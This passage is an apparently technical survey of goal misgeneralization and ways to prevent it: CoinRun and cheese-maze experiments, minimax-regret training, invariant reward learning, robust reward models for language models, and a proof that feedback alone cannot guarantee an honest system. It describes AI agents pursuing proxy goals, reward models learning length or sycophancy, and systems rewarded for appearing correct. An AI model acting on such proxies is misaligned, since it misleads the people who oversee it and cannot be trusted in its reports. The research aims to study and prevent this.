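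The coin is in its usual place in every training level, so no mixture or reweighting of those levels includes the test levels, where it is elsewhere. Extrapolating with negative weights doesn't help either, because the test levels have zero probability in training and any multiple of zero is zero. A Wasserstein ball can contain the test levels, but if the transport cost is a plain pixel distance, a radius large enough to let the opponent move the coin may also let it erase an enemy. An intervention set in which only the coin's position varies contains the test levels and excludes levels with an enemy erased.

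When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that it kept relying on location unless the region containing the cheese was quite large.

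The formal definition of this failure compares two explanations of an agent's behavior under the shift: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the first explanation fits better and the agent receives little of the intended reward. In a grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for one that had lost its way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

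The goal an agent will learn is hard to predict when its training fits more than one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following color over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to follow shape over color. Agents trained on two goals in succession also kept some of their preferences from the first stage, even for features that were irrelevant to the second.

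### Choosing training levels by regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when training does include levels that separate the two goals, but only rarely. In one environment, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes. A policy that always goes to the corner then has an average return (total reward) of 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce this policy. The paper's first theorem generalizes this argument to any case where the share of levels that separate the goals is no larger than the optimization error.

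An adversary that chooses the training levels can make the rare ones common. The obvious counterpart of worst-case loss would be to choose the levels where the policy has the lowest return. But walls block the cheese completely in some mazes, and every policy has a return of zero there:

| Maze | Return of "go to the cheese" | Return of "go to the corner" | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
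| Cheese in the corner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both policies have a worst-case return of zero, so this criterion cannot separate them. Regret, the best possible return minus the policy's own, can. The largest regret is 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second. (Errors in recording severity raised the same problem earlier, because they increased every predictor's loss.)

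Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore minimize the worst-case expected regret,

$$\min_\pi\ \max_\Lambda\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)\Big],$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, and $\Lambda$ is any distribution over levels. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution over levels. This is their second theorem, and it rules out goal misgeneralization beyond that margin.

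For predictors, a set containing every distribution led to a useless constant guess. Here the set is useful because the levels can vary freely while the rule for rewards stays fixed, much as causal invariance lets the features vary while the mechanism for $Y$ stays fixed.

The researchers compared ordinary training on a fixed distribution of levels with two adversarial methods. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. The other also edits the stored levels to make new ones. The share of training levels that distinguished the right goal from the wrong one ranged from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training needed about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the three environments, and about 1% in the third. In the environment where the cheese was usually in the corner, every adversarial method succeeded at 1%. The editing method was robust at every positive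 share in all three environments when it used the exact regret.

When the adversary selected mazes for low return instead of regret, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of its stored mazes in most runs, as expected from the table. The resulting policies failed even in ordinary mazes.

Exact regret is rarely available, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical version substitutes the highest return the agent has achieved so far in that level. In an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests, high returns were hard to achieve by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimates misled the adversary and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

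The permitted edits also determine the ambiguity set. In the main experiments, edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting position but could not move the cheese, so if no training level separated the goals, the adversary could not create one that did. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, which is an intervention on the spurious attribute, the method learned the right goal even if the original levels always had the cheese in the corner.

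### Learning rewards from varied demonstrations

When nobody can write down a reward, people can often still demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from these demonstrations, but the inferred reward can depend on spurious features, such as the route that most of the experts happened to take. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) treat each group of experts as an environment. They assume that the experts share a goal and that their differences come from interventions that do not affect that goal.

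They considered group DRO, but it covers only mixtures of the groups, so they use the gradient penalty of invariant risk minimization instead. In the simplest version of their model, the reward is a weighted sum of learned features $\varphi$, and trajectories with a higher reward are exponentially more likely. The penalty for group $e$ is then

$$\big\|\mathbb E_e[\varphi]-\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[\varphi]\big\|^2,$$

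the squared difference between the average features of that group's demonstrations and those of the model's trajectories.

For example, suppose two groups of experts always reach the same square, but one group takes the upper path 90% of the time and the other takes it 10% of the time. If a share $p$ of the model's trajectories use the upper path, the penalties for the feature "used the upper path" add up to $(0.9-p)^2+(0.1-p)^2$, which is at least 0.32. The feature "reached the square" averages 1 in both groups, so its penalty is zero if the model always reaches the square. Training the features to reduce the penalty therefore favors the destination over the path.

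They tested this on five simulated robots that learn to move. For each robot, they learned a reward from ten demonstrations, changed the robot's body mass, and trained a new policy with that reward. Using three algorithms on each robot gave 15 comparisons. The invariance penalty led to a higher true return than no penalty in all 15, and a higher return than a standard smoothness penalty in 14. With one algorithm, a two-legged walker's return was −3 without a penalty, 3,388 with the smoothness penalty, and 4,163 with the invariance penalty.

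The comparison probably favors the new method somewhat, because the researchers chose the penalty strength separately for each robot and tried more settings for their own penalty. Returns also varied widely between runs. The variety in the demonstrations was artificial, since it came from adding random noise to the actions of trained policies.

The method would not help with the original CoinRun levels. If every expert finishes at the right end because the coin is always there, both "touched the coin" and "reached the right end" average 1 in every group, so the method penalizes neither. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies invariant risk minimization to text, also stresses that spurious correlations must vary between the training environments.

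### What low regret implies about an agent's knowledge

The two methods above try to produce a robust agent. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent is robust, meaning that it has low regret under a large enough family of interventions, its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. When the regret is small, the bound on the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows linearly with the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

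The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on and wins 1 if it is right. Turning on the switch lights the lamp with an unknown probability $p$ above one half.

1. Tell the agent that somebody has turned on the switch with probability $q$, and has otherwise forced the lamp off. The lamp is on with probability $qp$.
2. Raise $q$ from zero. An optimal agent starts betting on "on" when $qp=0.5$.
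3. If it does so at $q=0.625$, then $p$ must be 0.8. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may change its bet slightly too early or too late, and $p$ can lie anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The regret bound holds for every local intervention on every variable in the environment, and for all random mixtures of such interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a constant or transforms its value without regard to the other variables. Moving an object is an example.
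- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. An agent that does equally well without being told also satisfies the theorem.
- The agent's decision does not influence the environment variables that determine its utility.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment.
- The variables include all common causes, although the agent need not observe them all, and the utility function is known.

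Even then, the result holds only for almost all causal models. The exceptions are finely tuned models, such as those in which a variable changes the variance of the utility but never its average.

The two-feature example shows why adaptation requires causal knowledge. Thermometer noise of variance 2 makes (0.75, 0.25) optimal under the true graph but leaves (0.5, 0.5) optimal under the reversed one. The behavior of an agent that adapts correctly to this noise therefore reveals the direction of the arrow. If we allow a regret of 0.25, the agent can keep (0.5, 0.5) under both graphs, and its behavior no longer reveals the direction.

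The theorem doesn't cover CoinRun because the agent's moves change the state of the game, which affects later rewards. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) obtains a similar result for agents that can pursue many different goals.

But an agent can have a causal model and the skill to use it, and still have the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt measure regret against one given utility function. An agent that reaches the right-hand end of every level, however we edit the level, has low regret for "reach the right-hand end" and may have learned an excellent model of the game. Their converse theorem shows that the same model could be used to pursue any other utility function defined on its variables, including the intended one.

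### Reward models and language-model agents

Language models often learn from human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to give the chosen answer a higher score, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. If people usually choose the longer answer because it contains more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself.

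Several recent methods make this process robust to distributions within a ball around the preference data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) minimizes the reward model's worst-case loss over such a ball. It reweights small batches of comparisons, much as Duchi and Namkoong reweight examples, and then makes the language model's training robust in a similar way. According to *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), other researchers have developed Wasserstein, KL and total variation versions. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies KL and chi-square sets to spans of text within an answer.

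Reweighting cannot add missing cases here either, so if the longer answer won every comparison in the data, no distribution in the usual kind of f-divergence ball would include a comparison that the shorter answer won. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a group-robust method that uses several preference datasets, but this helps only if at least one of them contains such comparisons.

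Counterfactual augmentation can create the missing cases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a language model to write pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality. These edits can also change irrelevant features, so it adds pairs labeled as ties. To make a tie, it takes two answers to the same question and attaches them to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so a reward model that still prefers one of them, for example because it has bullet points, incurs a loss.

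*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead splits the model's internal representation into a causal and a non-causal part, and trains the non-causal part to carry no information about the reward. It tests invariance to response length and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

Errors in the learned goal matter more when a language model acts on its own for a long time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that feedback may reward an agent for appearing correct, and that even a small difference between the learned and intended goals can affect many later actions before anyone notices. One proposed remedy is to score each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. The evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics, where people can check each step. It does not show that scoring steps detects an agent pursuing the wrong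 goal over a long task.

### Who decides what is irrelevant to the goal

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to decide which attributes are irrelevant to the goal, and the training signal lacked this information. In the original CoinRun levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right end" would have produced the same rewards, so causal analysis of those levels cannot determine which goal is the right one. For a robot that should leave a building by the exit, the right goal might be to reach a location, as in "reach the right end".

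Each method gets this information from an assumption or a prior judgment. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that whatever the experts have in common is the goal, so their method would treat a habit shared by all the experts as part of the goal. The tied pairs for reward models depend on a prior judgment about what makes an answer good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in levels where the goals differ, and that the agent can train on those levels.

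The objection is weaker when the reward is a computer program, as in a game, because the program already gives the right reward wherever the coin is, so the designer only has to generate the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method does not require knowing the proxy goal in advance, so a designer who lets the adversary edit everything in the simulator never has to think of the coin's position in particular. The 2% result also suggests that a small amount of such information can be enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that collected the coin after further experience in the test levels without rewards. Seeing those levels can show that the two goals differ, but the agent still needs a rule for choosing between them.

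It is much stronger when the reward depends on a person who cannot check the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers see the same report, but neither they nor the system can observe whether the sun was shining. The system might learn to report what it believes, or to give the answer the developers would judge true. If their judgments are always correct in training, both goals earn the same reward.

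Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behavior is guaranteed to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An adversary could look for situations where the two goals lead to different answers, but the developers' judgments would be wrong in exactly those situations, and training on those judgments would reward the wrong goal. The theorem does not rule out strategies that also examine how the system arrives at its answers.
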